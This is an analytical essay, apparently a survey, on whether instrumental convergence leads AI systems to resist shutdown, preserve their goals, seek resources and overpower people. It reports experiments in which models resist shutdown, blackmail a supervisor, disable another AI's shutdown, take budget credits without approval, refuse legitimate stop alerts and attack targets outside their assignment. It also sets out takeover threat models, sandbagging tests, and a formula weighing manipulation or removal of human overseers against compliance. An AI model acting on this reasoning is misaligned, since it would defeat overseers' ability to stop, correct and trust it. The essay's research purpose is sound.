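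This reply is a good one for an AI with roughly decent goals. It doesn't help much with the pi calculator, because people's alarm is no evidence that its decimals are wrong. So the conflict over shutdown is strongest for the systems people would most want to stop, and how common such systems are depends on the goal premise.

An AI can also try to stay switched on without resisting anyone. *SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) had language models work as system administrators and warned some of them that they would be terminated if they passed fewer than 70% of their tests. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 often went back to repair tasks it had failed earlier, and explained in its written reasoning that it was doing so because of the threshold. This is a form of self-preservation that most employers would welcome.

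Thornley proposes training agents that don't care how long they run. Such an agent prefers one future to another only if the two are equally long. Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained simple agents this way in small grid worlds. The agents collected coins efficiently but chose almost at random between longer and shorter games. Thorstad thinks this wastes opportunities. In one of his examples, pressing a button extends the game from two steps to five and lets the agent collect both coins, but the agent presses it only about half the time. The more coins the extra steps would bring, the greater the loss. That loss might still be worth accepting if dangerous resistance to shutdown is likely enough.

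### Keeping the same goals

Goal preservation also threatens human control from the start, because developers who have given an AI the wrong goal need to be able to change it. Bostrom thinks that for software this subgoal is in a sense more fundamental than survival, because any copy with the same goal can carry on the work.

He allows some exceptions. An AI might drop part of a complicated goal to save storage space if that part was very unlikely to matter. It might also have a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming compassionate. People sometimes change their goals willingly too. Someone who decides to have a child may expect to love the child for its own sake, even though they don't feel that love yet.

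Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler go further in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025). They argue that instrumental rationality only requires an agent to take suitable means to the goals it has, not to preserve those goals. Suppose that an AI works hard at calculating pi on Monday, then abandons that goal on Tuesday and starts counting sand. It did everything the goal called for until it gave the goal up, so it never failed to pursue a goal it had at the time.

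The argument is persuasive about an agent that gives up a goal of its own accord. It leaves room for the kind of reflection that Müller and Cannon thought a general intelligence would engage in, and it means that changing its mind would not make an AI a bad planner. But it helps less when developers want to change the goal. If the AI learns on Monday that they will rewrite its goal on Tuesday, stopping them is a means to a goal it still has, and the conflict premise requires only this case.

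An AI with a good reason to keep its goals could pursue goal preservation harmlessly by telling its developers why changing those goals would be a mistake and then letting them decide. Better still, one of its final goals could be to accept their corrections, so protecting that goal would mean protecting their ability to correct the AI.

### Thinking better and building better tools

Neither cognitive enhancement nor better technology has to leave anyone worse off. For example, a program that finds a faster way to do its calculations uses less electricity. Better reasoning also isn't always useful to an agent. Bostrom's example is the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain.

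An AI's self-improvement conflicts with human interests when it requires resources that people want, such as chips, power or land for laboratories. Conflict can also begin before the AI needs more resources. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that a superintelligence limited to a fixed set of computers would rewrite its code to become smarter and hide this from the people monitoring it. This would take no chips from anyone, but the overseers would understand the system less and less.

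New technology can also hurt people who own nothing that the AI needs. Bostrom mentions the Luddites, handloom weavers who opposed mechanical looms because the looms made their skills obsolete. The looms were more efficient, but the weavers were right that the looms were against their interests. An AI that cared about the weavers could introduce looms more slowly or share the profits, but one that cared only about cloth would have no reason to do either.

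### Resources, and the matter in human bodies

Whether an AI's pursuit of resources conflicts with human interests depends on scarcity. An AI that rents spare computers at night is not competing with anyone, but one that buys farmland for data centres may be, even if it pays the full market price, because rising food prices hurt people who had no part in the sale.

Bostrom thinks that the largest resources are in space. An AI with advanced technology could gradually colonise much of the observable universe with self-reproducing probes, and would only have to build the first probe itself. Using those distant resources seems harmless to humans, because as far as we know nobody lives out there, but the AI has to start somewhere, and the Earth's mines, factories and power plants are the closest.

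Bostrom is right that human beings are physical resources, but they make up a tiny share of the Earth's matter. If the average weight of the world's 8.1 billion people, including children, is 50 kilograms, their bodies together weigh about 4 × 10¹¹ kilograms, the same as about 0.15 cubic kilometres of rock. The Earth weighs about 6 × 10²⁴ kilograms, roughly 15 trillion times as much. Bodies are also mostly water, which is easy to find elsewhere.

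So it would be odd for an AI to hunt people down for their atoms. A defender of the argument could reply that the AI might still want the planet's material. Taking the whole planet apart would kill us and use our atoms along with everything else, even if our bodies were worth little to the AI.

The things people use are worth far more to an AI than their bodies are. A person runs on about 100 watts of food energy, so all of us together run on about 0.8 trillion watts. Our machines, vehicles and buildings use about 20 trillion. We also farm close to half of the world's habitable land, and we operate the mines and factories that turn rock into computers. (Sunlight is a further resource, and an AI that blocked enough of it would starve us.)

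An AI's motive to deal with a threat doesn't depend on quantities like these. A few engineers who can switch off an AI may matter more to it than a mountain range. But much of the industry an AI would want needs people to run it, so the AI has a reason to keep them around until it can replace them.

| Subgoal | Human interest at stake | Where conflict begins | A harmless way to meet it |
|---|---|---|---|
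| Self-preservation | Being able to stop the AI | One system resists one shutdown request | Do work that people want to continue |
| Keeping goals unchanged | Being able to correct the AI | Developers first try to change its goals | Object openly, then accept the decision |
| Cognitive enhancement | Being able to understand and check the AI | It outgrows its overseers, or needs contested chips and power | Reason more efficiently on the same computers, under inspection |
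| Better technology | Jobs, safety and the environment | New tools spread widely, or need contested land and energy | Develop tools that use fewer inputs and that people choose to adopt |
| Resource acquisition | Livelihoods and, in the extreme case, survival | The AI seizes scarce resources or outbids people for necessities | Buy what others are willing to spare, or use what nobody needs |

### Four ways to deal with a human veto

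The strongest motives come from what people can do and what they control, so it matters whether an AI could deal with people without destroying them. Clark (2026) considers several ways it could in the preprint *The Veto Variable*. He calls people's standing power to stop or redirect an AI their veto. Its strength depends on whether people can intervene and how likely they are to do so.

If there is a probability v that people will use the veto, and using it would cost the AI L units of its goal, then the veto costs the AI d = v × L units on average. Other things equal, the AI would do better if d were smaller, almost regardless of what its goal is. Clark compares four responses:

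- Compliance: the AI accepts the risk and gets on with its work.
- Indispensability: it makes itself so useful that people don't want to intervene.
- Influence: it changes what people believe or want, so that they are less likely to intervene.
- Removal: it takes away people's power to intervene, by killing them or in some other way.

Compliance is the baseline. The gain from any other response is

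R = q × Δ − c − p × (d′ − d)

Here q is the chance that the response works, Δ is how much it saves if it does, and c is the loss from the attempt itself. The last part covers attempts that backfire, where p is the chance of provoking an intervention that wouldn't otherwise have happened and d′ is the loss from that intervention.

Suppose complete success is worth 100 units to the AI, and there is a 10% chance of a veto that would reduce this by 60, so the expected loss d is 6. Removing humanity would avoid that loss, but the AI would lose everything that people supply, such as electricity, spare parts and repairs. If those are worth 30 units, the AI ends up 24 units worse off, even if removal takes no resources and is certain to work.

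Now suppose that a quiet campaign of influence has an even chance of halving d and a 1% chance of provoking a veto, which would lose the AI 60 units. The campaign itself uses up half a unit. On average, the AI gains 1.5 units from the chance of success and loses 0.5 on the campaign and 0.54 from the risk of a veto, so it does 0.46 units better than by complying. If the chance of a veto were 2%, compliance would be slightly better.

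With these numbers, people are an obstacle, but the AI still has no reason to destroy them. Clark doesn't claim to know which response would serve an AI best in practice, because nobody has measured the quantities. Some of them will probably also change, since a more capable AI needs less from people and so loses less by removing them. The formula covers only a single decision, so it can't represent an AI that spends years gaining influence and independence and then removes people once it would lose little by doing so. An AI could also escape a veto without fighting anyone, by copying itself to machines that people don't control.

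Clark's most interesting claim is that even a benevolent AI could disempower people. An AI whose goal requires people to exist and do well can't achieve it by killing everyone, but it could still manipulate the people able to overrule it. Clark estimates very roughly that 20,000 people work at the leading AI laboratories and their regulators, which is about one person in 400,000. If an AI adds up everyone's welfare and counts manipulation as a loss only to the people it manipulates, even ruining the lives of all 20,000 would barely affect the total, so it would do this for a small benefit to everyone else. People would be healthy and comfortable but unable to overrule the AI, without any conflict over land or energy.

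This depends on how the goal counts people's control over their own affairs. The loophole closes if the AI regards losing that control as a harm to everyone it governs, because the total harm then grows with the population. It also closes if the AI treats manipulating even one overseer as forbidden, whatever the benefit.

The argument also assumes that the AI's goal is "settled", meaning that the AI doesn't think oversight could correct any of its mistakes. But an AI that is sure of its goal may still want overseers who can catch its mistakes in pursuing it. If overseers would prevent 8 units' worth of mistakes on average, and their interference would lose the AI 6, it would do better to keep them. Clark accepts that nobody knows how common settled AIs would be. His argument is therefore most worrying when an AI is both powerful and overconfident.

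### Shutdown experiments on language models

Researchers have begun to test for some of these subgoals directly, and the best-known tests involve shutdown. According to Thorstad, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen leading models a series of maths problems, and partway through told them that asking for the next problem would run a script to shut them down. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

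Resistance fell sharply when the researchers told the models to allow the shutdown. GPT-5 stopped resisting entirely and o3 resisted 2% of the time, but Grok 4 still resisted 72% of the time. When the researchers told Grok 4 that this instruction took priority over all others, its rate also fell to 2%. Thorstad points out that the experiment involved one type of task, that neither shutting down nor continuing affected anyone's safety, and that most of the persistent resistance came from one model.

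In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) of Google DeepMind looked for the cause by running a similar test on the company's Gemini 2.5 Pro model, 1,000 times for each version of the instructions. With no advance warning, the model complied at once only 7% of the time, though saving its work or looking around first counted as a failure. When they told it beforehand to allow a shutdown, it complied 84% of the time. When they made it clear that shutting down mattered more than finishing the maths, it complied every time, even if they added that they would wipe it and replace it with a newer model. It also complied every time if the shutdown came after it had finished the task.

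Its written reasoning suggested confusion. The reasoning raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle in 33% of failures in the original version and 89% of failures in the version with a warning. Rajamanoharan and Nanda compare this to an escape room. If you found the key to the next door and a voice announced that taking it would end the game early, you might reasonably think the real puzzle was how to take it anyway.

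They conclude that the experiment provides little evidence that the models value survival for its own sake. One commenter thought this missed the point, because the model had noticed that shutdown would stop it from finishing its task. That is how instrumental convergence is supposed to work, and the model had just given more weight to a clear instruction. Developers can't write a clear instruction against every harmful shortcut in advance. A reply distinguished between goals a model picks up from its current instructions and goals it carries from task to task. The first kind is much easier to manage if people can reliably add a rule to the instructions.

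The experiments show, on a small scale, the reasoning Bostrom described. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) likewise attributes such behaviour to the pursuit of goals by systems with tools and some awareness of their situation, rather than to a survival instinct. But resisting shutdown for the sake of a maths quiz doesn't show that a system has any plans beyond the quiz.

Some results fit instrumental convergence poorly. In a 2025 Anthropic experiment that Thorstad describes, Claude 4 read fictional emails revealing that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. It threatened to expose the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. In another version, the models had no explicit goal and learned that their replacement would have the same goals, but most still resorted to blackmail. An agent that cared only about its goals would have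 had little reason to blackmail anyone, because its successor would pursue them just as well. Anthropic's researchers suspected that the behavior came from a mixture of a desire for survival, bad reasoning and distrust of the scenario.

Researchers from Berkeley and Santa Cruz tested whether models would protect each other. Google's Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism of another AI that it had a good history with in 99.7% of trials, according to Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026). It is hard to see how protecting another model would help with an unrelated goal. The behavior looks more like loyalty, or an imitation of loyalty learned from human writing. Fortune also reports that a Google DeepMind team found that attempts at self-preservation dropped to almost nothing when prompts didn't stress the importance of the model's goals. Dawn Song,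 one of the researchers who tested whether models would protect each other, told Fortune that their prompts contained no such emphasis.

### Experiments on taking resources and breaking rules

In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) tried to make their tests more like ordinary office work. They gave ten models seven tasks, each with an official procedure and a tempting shortcut. In one, the model had to keep a cloud service running on a tight budget. It could reduce the service and ask for more money, or take credits from another team without approval. In another, a cost limit was about to end a computing job, and the shortcut was to tamper with the limit. Each model attempted eight versions of each task three times, for a total of 1,680 runs.

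The models took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of these, and GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 never took it. Some versions of the tasks permitted the shortcut, and the reported differences between versions imply that 18 of the 86 cases came from those. Without those versions, the rate is 68 out of 1,260, or 5.4%.

Whether the official procedure worked mattered most. The models took the shortcut in 4 of the 210 ordinary runs, and in 37 of 210 when the researchers had blocked the official route. Telling the models that success was critical made no difference. In versions where the shortcut was allowed, models used it much less when it didn't help with the task, which is some evidence that they took it because it was useful, as instrumental convergence would suggest.

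Not all the models responded the same way when their route to a goal was blocked. When GLM-5.1 was 500 credits short, it took the credits from another team and wrote that the finance department would sort it out afterwards. GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished. The researchers found no sign of coherent long-term planning against the people the models were working for.

Azarm and colleagues measured similar behaviour in models acting as system administrators. They ran seven models through 2,800 tasks in total and used another language model as a judge to detect unnecessary power-seeking. The judge flagged 51 cases, and human reviewers agreed with 40 of them, or 1.4% of all tasks. Before this review, the judge had found resource acquisition in 0.87% of tasks on average and self-preservation in 0.34%. When the researchers instructed a model to seek power, the judge flagged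 it every time, so it could at least recognise blatant cases. However, the reviewers checked only some of the tasks the judge had labelled harmless and assumed it was right about the rest.

After correction, the rates for individual models ranged from 0% to 5.6%. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate, partly because it kept starting tasks that nobody had assigned to it yet. Azarm and colleagues regard this as confusion more than ambition. Threatening the models with termination didn't increase the overall rate. Each task lasted at most 25 turns, which the researchers acknowledge may be too short for convergent subgoals to emerge.

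They counted refusals to stop separately, and these were far more common. During some tasks, the models received a security alert telling them to abandon their work. The alert included a code that their original instructions had told them to expect. GPT-5.2 refused in about 40% of runs, usually because it doubted the alert was authentic. Claude Opus 4.6 refused 60% to 70% of the alerts because it thought someone had stolen the code and was trying to trick it. The alerts were legitimate, and an engineer in a real emergency would have been unable to stop the system, though such suspicion could be useful against a real attacker.

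## Whether an AI could overcome human opposition

The engineers in that experiment couldn't have stopped the system by sending an alert, but they could still have cut the power. The argument for catastrophe requires an AI that can defeat the people trying to stop it, which is much harder than ignoring their request. The capability premise is that an AI, or a group of AIs, could overcome human opposition, including governments, armies, companies and any other machines people have on their side.

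Published arguments support the premise in two ways. Bostrom imagines a single AI that pulls so far ahead that nobody can resist it. Carlsmith's more recent work, which doesn't depend on a single dominant AI, describes a world in which people stay in control only because AI systems don't try to take over, or because people manage to deny them the means to do so.

### One AI that gets there first

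Bostrom's version depends on "takeoff", the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. As Bales and colleagues explain, he thinks the speed of progress depends on optimisation power, which is the quality-weighted effort that goes into improving AI, and recalcitrance, which is how hard the next improvement is to make.

rate of improvement = optimisation power / recalcitrance

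At first, people supply most of the effort that goes into improving AI. Bostrom uses the term "crossover" for the point when AI systems begin to supply most of it. After that, each improvement adds to the effort available for the next one.

The AI's growth then depends on recalcitrance. Suppose effort rises in proportion to the AI's ability. If recalcitrance stays the same, ability doubles at regular intervals. If recalcitrance doubles whenever ability does, the two increases cancel out and ability grows by the same amount each year. If recalcitrance halves whenever ability doubles, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and the formula gives infinite ability after a finite time.

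*Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) describes one of Bostrom's models, in which intelligence doubles after 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Nothing real becomes infinite, so the model must break down at some point, and the dispute is over how early. Bostrom calls a takeoff fast if it lasts minutes, hours or days and moderate if it lasts months or years, and he thinks a takeoff is very likely to be either fast or moderate.

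The speed of takeoff matters because it determines how large an advantage a head start gives. Suppose one developer is six months ahead of its nearest rival and both are improving at the same rate. If ability doubles once a year, the leader's AI is about 1.4 times as able as the rival's. If ability doubles every month, it is 64 times as able. A lead that gives a modest edge in a slow takeoff could therefore be a decisive strategic advantage in a fast one. A fast takeoff also leaves people less time to notice that a system is misbehaving and respond.

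### Would self-improvement run away?

Thorstad doubts that such growth would last long enough, because researchers tend to find the easy ideas first. In the 1950s, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, the same amount led to fewer than one. Research on computer chips became eighteen times less productive between 1971 and 2014, and the industry kept up its pace only by spending far more. Thorstad thinks AIs doing research would face the same difficulty, because the problems get harder no matter who works on them.

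He adds that one slow step can hold up a whole process. If an AI makes nine-tenths of a job instantaneous but can't speed up the rest, the job gets only ten times faster. Some slow steps are physical, such as mining materials and building chip factories that cost billions of dollars. Adding computing power also has diminishing returns. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction, exponential increases in computing power have brought roughly linear gains in performance.

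Fast growth can also stop. A 1960 model of world population, fitted to the accelerating growth of the time, predicted an infinite number of people by 2026.

The philosopher David Chalmers gave a more direct argument for runaway growth. He claimed that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. His evidence was that Alan Turing could design a computer while an average person could design nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that this is one example from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. Bales and colleagues are more sympathetic, pointing out that the proportion only has to hold until AI is far beyond human level, and that the improvements can come slowly and by trial and error. But they doubt whether intelligence is the kind of quantity that can be 10% larger, and conclude that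 neither side has made a fully convincing case.

Thorstad's objections are strongest against the claim he set out to refute, that growth will continue through many orders of magnitude. He accepts that diminishing returns may not be a severe obstacle to research that goes only a little beyond current knowledge. The capability premise doesn't specify how much smarter than people an AI must be, and if a tenfold advantage were enough to win, it wouldn't matter much if a thousandfold one were impossible.

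It is also not enough to show that ideas get harder to find, because the supply of researchers might grow even faster. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, worked out what would have to be true for AI progress to keep accelerating even if people stopped adding researchers and computing power. They call this self-sustaining acceleration, and it requires the product of three numbers to be greater than 1:

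- how much algorithms improve for a given increase in research effort
- how much a more capable AI adds to research effort
- how much better algorithms add to an AI's capability

They put the first number at about 1, because the efficiency of algorithms and the effort spent on improving them have both roughly tripled every year. They put the third at about 6.5, using a scale based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. For the product to exceed 1, the second number must be more than 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index would have to make AI research about 15% more productive. They estimate from reports of how much AI helps engineers that the actual figure since the launch of coding agents has been about 9%, which makes the product about 0.6.

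So the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself, but progress can still be fast, because people are adding researchers and computing power, and AI makes those additions go further. The 9% also seems to be rising, but the 15% threshold may be too low. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. If research effort is growing faster than Cunningham and colleagues assumed, each increase in effort is producing less improvement than they estimated, and the threshold is higher.

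Crossing the threshold wouldn't guarantee an explosion either. The loop could weaken again if AI systems lacked good judgement about which experiments to run, or if there weren't enough chips to run them on. Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish narrow capabilities from broad ones. An AI could become far better at making training more efficient without getting much better at anything else. That would be an intelligence explosion by some measures, but it wouldn't help the AI negotiate with a government or run a steelworks.

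### From intelligence to power

Katja Grace argues in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (AI Impacts, 2022) that an AI better than the best people at most intellectual work would gain surprisingly little power from that alone. She compares Alice, a stone-age genius who might struggle all day to get a pot of water, with Bob, an average American today who can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob benefits from knowledge, tools and organisations that other people built over generations.

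An AI twice as clever as any human wouldn't have weapons twice as good. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took about a hundred thousand people several years. It took that much work even with the help of the mathematician John von Neumann, one of the cleverest people of his time.

Copying weakens this argument. A developer that has trained one AI can run many copies of it, and a hundred thousand copies, each as capable as a member of the Manhattan Project's staff, would match that workforce. Grace's doubts are about small numbers of superhuman minds. She accepts that AI systems could make great progress if together they were more capable than a large number of people, and she guesses that they would be better than people at absorbing society's knowledge and at coordinating.

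Copying software costs almost nothing, but each running copy needs chips and electricity. Grace thinks the amount of AI labour is an empirical question that the usual argument leaves out. Suppose a company could run a million copies, each doing the work of three people because it never sleeps. Together they would do the work of 3 million people, less than a tenth of one percent of the world's workforce of about 3.6 billion. The copies could achieve a great deal if they all worked on one secret project, but their owner would notice that they had stopped doing customers' work.

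The copies would also have to work together. Carlsmith thinks that copies of one model are more likely than other AI systems to share long-term goals, and that their flaws will be highly correlated. But cooperation isn't guaranteed. Each copy might want power only for itself, as clones of a selfish psychopath would, and people can monitor the messages between copies. Monitoring may not be enough, though. An AI assigned to check another's work could approve something harmful without any communication between them, because each can predict what the other will do.

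Speed is another advantage, since software can think much faster than a brain, but the rest of the world doesn't speed up with it. If a medicine takes ten years to develop and five of those years go on trials that nobody can shorten, an infinitely fast thinker would still need five years. Grace describes a possible future in which science becomes very fast only in areas where thinking was the main bottleneck, and medicine isn't one of them. Speed would help an AI most in work such as programming and hacking, or in a crisis where minutes matter.

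An AI that was good at research might invent weapons or machines that nobody else had. Grace asks how much room there is to improve on human performance. She guesses there is a lot, but doesn't think this is obvious. Nobody can beat a competent opponent at tic-tac-toe, and even a brilliant forecaster may not be able to predict the weather much further ahead than people already do. The AI also has to be compared with people who use the best available AI tools. An AI that makes art would be much faster than an artist in 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than an artist using an image generator in late 2022.

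Grace acknowledges that in a contest, being slightly better than an opponent can be enough to win. A fight for control is a contest, so her point about room for improvement is less reassuring here than in medicine or weather forecasting. Her point about tools still applies if people have AI tools that are nearly as good as the AI they oppose and that remain on their side.

An AI could use persuasion to get people to act for it. Hackenburg and colleagues (June 2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a preprint from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, found that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. This makes it hard to argue that AI can't be much more persuasive than people. But giving to charity is a small favour that many people are already inclined to do, and a general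 who receives a strange request can consult colleagues. Grace describes possible futures in which persuasion has limits. In one, people soon become resistant to better advertising. In another, AI systems are very persuasive but are kept from winning mainly because people know they are bent on taking power. Even then, there is a constant risk that people will willingly hand it to them.

An AI would also need some control over the physical world. Today it would depend on millions of workers to mine copper and repair power lines. This is probably the best reason to think that no current AI could win a war against humanity, however clever it was. But this dependence protects people only as long as the economy needs human labour. People are working to automate factories, laboratories and weapons, and an AI could wait for them to finish.

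### Does intelligence pay?

Grace also questions whether intelligence reliably beats other advantages. Elephants are smarter than gnats but don't rule them. Among humans, she cites estimates that people with an IQ of 130 earn roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average intelligence, which is a modest advantage. Money, allies, legal rights and a reputation for honesty also bring power, and an AI may start without any of them. If it works for wages, the wages will probably go to its owner.

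Grace doubts the usual reply, which is that humans are all about equally intelligent, so we can learn little about something far more intelligent by comparing them. Chess programs reached human amateur level in the 1950s but didn't beat the world champion until 1997, so the range of human ability was wide enough to take them about forty years to cross.

A better reply is that, unlike a human genius, software can be copied and run around the clock. If someone with an IQ of 130 could make a million copies of themselves, all working continuously towards the same end, that person's income would be a poor guide to their influence. The copies would still need hardware to run on and work to do, so the doubts about chips and physical labour still apply.

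Grace's comparison with corporations is harder to dismiss. A corporation can do things that no individual can, has goals that differ from everyone else's, and seeks power. By the reasoning in the standard argument, corporations should already have destroyed us. Grace acknowledges possible explanations for why they haven't, such as that they are made of people, who can restrain them, but she thinks the argument should then mention these differences. It can do so quite easily, since a company with no human employees would have nobody to refuse an order or call a journalist. But the capability premise then becomes a claim that AI systems will be able to operate without people, which is much stronger than the claim that they will be cleverer than us.

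### A world already full of AI

Bostrom's scenario is easiest to picture if a superintelligence appears suddenly in a world like ours. Carlsmith finds it "disturbingly plausible", though not obvious, that the first superintelligence would have a decisive strategic advantage if takeoff were very fast. Even in a fairly fast takeoff, many slightly weaker AI systems would exist and have changed the world before the first superintelligence arrived.

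Some of those systems would belong to the company that built the new AI. Earlier models, perhaps in large numbers, would have spent months improving the company's computer security and testing its monitoring, and they might still be watching the new system. Other companies would have strong AI too, unless one project had already gained control of the field. It is unclear how much advantage a true superintelligence would have over huge numbers of fast AI copies that are only somewhat better than humans.

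Using AI systems to restrain other AIs makes it harder for one AI to take over alone, but people would then depend on those systems. Carlsmith thinks that tightly restricting a superintelligence would take an enormous amount of very capable AI labour. If the systems supplying that labour are also dangerous, they might join the AI they are supposed to restrain, or stop taking instructions.

He calls the broader danger "global vulnerability". It exists when people remain in power only through some combination of two things. One is that AI systems choose not to seek power even though they have a substantial chance of succeeding. The other is that people actively and successfully limit what those systems are able to do. A decisive strategic advantage is the extreme case. Several distinctions help to explain how the others differ:

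- A vulnerability is local if the worst outcome is something that people could recover from. An AI might be able to interfere with its own training, for example, but not escape from its developer.
- The AI's success might be nearly certain or just reasonably possible. Most people could perhaps rob a local shop and get away with it, but the chance of failure matters a great deal to whether they try.
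- One AI might be able to succeed alone, or it might need others.
- If several are involved, they might conspire or they might act separately. One company's AI might go rogue, and then the AI that people asked to stop it might go rogue too, without either having helped the other.

The capability premise says that AI systems could overcome human opposition, including the security measures that people actually use. Global vulnerability doesn't establish this premise. If an AI could take over when unrestrained but can't escape its restraints, the world is globally vulnerable but the premise is false. Carlsmith does give a reason to think that the premise could become true very quickly, since a single security failure might be enough.

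Carlsmith expects the default path to superintelligence to lead to global vulnerability of some kind, but he leaves open how hard it will then be to avoid disaster. People can also get help from ordinary software and AI tools, which aren't potential traitors because they have no long-term goals. Looking for security holes in code, for example, doesn't seem to require such goals. In some areas, defenders may have an advantage that lets weaker systems contain stronger ones.

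Carlsmith's version therefore assumes less about the technology than Bostrom's, but more about the AI's motives. An AI that is almost certain to win can ignore the consequences of losing, but one with a 20% chance has to weigh what it would lose by failing and how well it would do by cooperating.

### Where capabilities stood in autumn 2026

The most widely quoted measure of how long AI systems can work independently comes from METR, a research organisation that tests them. METR records how long skilled people take to do various tasks, mostly in software, and finds the task length at which an AI succeeds half of the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) gave 3.5 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in 2025. A later correction reduced the figures for recent models by up to 20%. By May 2026, METR put an early version of Anthropic's Claude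 Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that its tasks couldn't reliably measure anything longer.

METR's January figures implied that the time horizon had been doubling every 89 days since 2024. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, estimated that the length of task that models complete 80% of the time was doubling more slowly, every 4.2 months. Even at that rate, it would grow about sevenfold in a year.

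Of an AI's abilities, hacking bears most directly on whether it could escape from its developer. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, September 2026) describes the institute's pre-release tests of OpenAI's newest model, with OpenAI's filters for dangerous hacking turned off. In 29.2% of simulated runs, the model attacked targets outside its assignment through the software supply chain, without being asked to. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs.

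AI also helps with AI research, though how much is uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues report that technical workers surveyed by METR thought it made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, while Anthropic's documentation for Claude Mythos Preview gave a figure of about 4. The best models generally outperform people given 8 to 40 hours on an optimisation problem, but they still usually fail at complex debugging.

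These results make it difficult to argue that AI will remain incapable of long, independent work, but they are much weaker evidence that it could prevail against a whole society. A time horizon is the length of a task that an AI completes half the time when nobody is trying to stop it. A takeover would involve many such tasks in a row. If it took twenty steps, and each had an even chance of success, the chance of completing them all would be about one in a million. If each step had a 99% chance of success, it would be 82%. An AI could retry steps that failed unnoticed, but not those that alerted its opponents, so how reliably it avoids detection matters more than the length of its longest successful task.

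The tests also leave out most of the institutions and physical work that an AI would have to control. So far the wider economy has changed less than benchmark scores have. In a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, nine in ten said that AI had not affected productivity or employment at their firms over the previous three years. Firms can be slow to adopt a technology that works, so this doesn't show that AI is weak, but an AI that hardly anyone relies on has fewer ways to influence events.

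Tests can also underestimate an AI, because it may not be trying its best. John Danaher, on his blog Philosophical Disquisitions, compares a strategic AI to a pool player who loses a few games on purpose so that his opponent will bet more on the next one. He adds that if this possibility is taken seriously, no amount of testing could rule it out, and people might already have built a dangerous AI without knowing. This is a reason to treat a low score as weaker evidence than a high one, since an AI can hide an ability but can't display one it lacks. Low scores are still evidence, especially when researchers can read the system's reasoning and it fails in the same clumsy ways even when it has nothing to gain by failing.

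## How an AI would weigh seizing power against its best peaceful option

An AI might not try to seize power even if it could defeat people, or might try with only a modest chance of success. Instrumental convergence doesn't settle whether it would try, because it implies only that power would be of some use to the AI. The no-better-deal premise requires that seizing power, even with the difficulty and risk, be worth more to the AI than anything it could get peacefully.

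Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, argued that the chance of an AI attacking people depends mainly on how the value it expects from cooperation compares with the value of a successful attack and of a failed one. In 2025 Carlsmith broke this comparison into parts. He thinks people who appeal to instrumental convergence, himself included, have often been too vague, pointing to some incentive to seek power without asking whether it outweighs the AI's other incentives. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), he had called it "a bad inference" to conclude that an AI will actively try to get power because power would be useful to it, especially if the AI isn't much more powerful than people.

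### Conditions on agency and motivation

Carlsmith begins with what must be true of an AI before the comparison matters at all. Four of his conditions concern agency:

- The AI can search for plans, choose between them and carry them out.
- Planning drives its behaviour on the occasion in question. A language model can write a decent business plan without choosing its words by predicting what they will bring about.
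- It sticks to a plan for long enough to finish it, unlike many people who resolve to go to the gym every day.
- Its search includes plans for seizing power.

An AI might not consider plans to seize power because it would reject them anyway, or because it has overlooked them. Someone fetching coffee doesn't think of conquering the world to make sure of getting it, and would dismiss the idea if it came up. A man without a conscience might also not think of robbing his elderly neighbour, but he would happily do it if he thought of it. Anyone who relies on an AI overlooking such plans is relying on a superintelligence to keep making mistakes.

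The other two conditions concern motivation. The AI must care at least partly about outcomes in the world, and it must care about outcomes far enough in the future that it has time to gain power and then use it. Gallow's milk-fetching Sia wouldn't care about outcomes that distant.

Carlsmith thinks AI agents already meet most of these conditions, at least weakly, and that companies want them to, since a good assistant makes plans and carries them out. He is less sure about the time horizon, because companies have little commercial reason to build an AI that cares about the entire future. But an AI can come to care about it by accident, for instance if it is trained to be harmless and ends up wanting to prevent harm centuries from now.

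### The comparison as a formula

An AI that meets these conditions can compare its best plan for seizing power with its best peaceful option. Carlsmith thinks its choice depends on its odds and on four attitudes:

- Ambition: how much it values the power it would have if it succeeded.
- Inhibition: how much it dislikes what it would have to do along the way.
- Failure aversion: how much it dislikes trying and failing.
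- Satisfaction: how good its best peaceful option is, by its own standards.

His example is an employee who could hack into her company's payment system. She thinks she has an even chance of getting away with about $10 million, but she would then have to live abroad under a false name. She may also like her job, and she may not want to lie and steal, as the plan requires. If she fails, the hack might simply not work, or she might be caught by the police.

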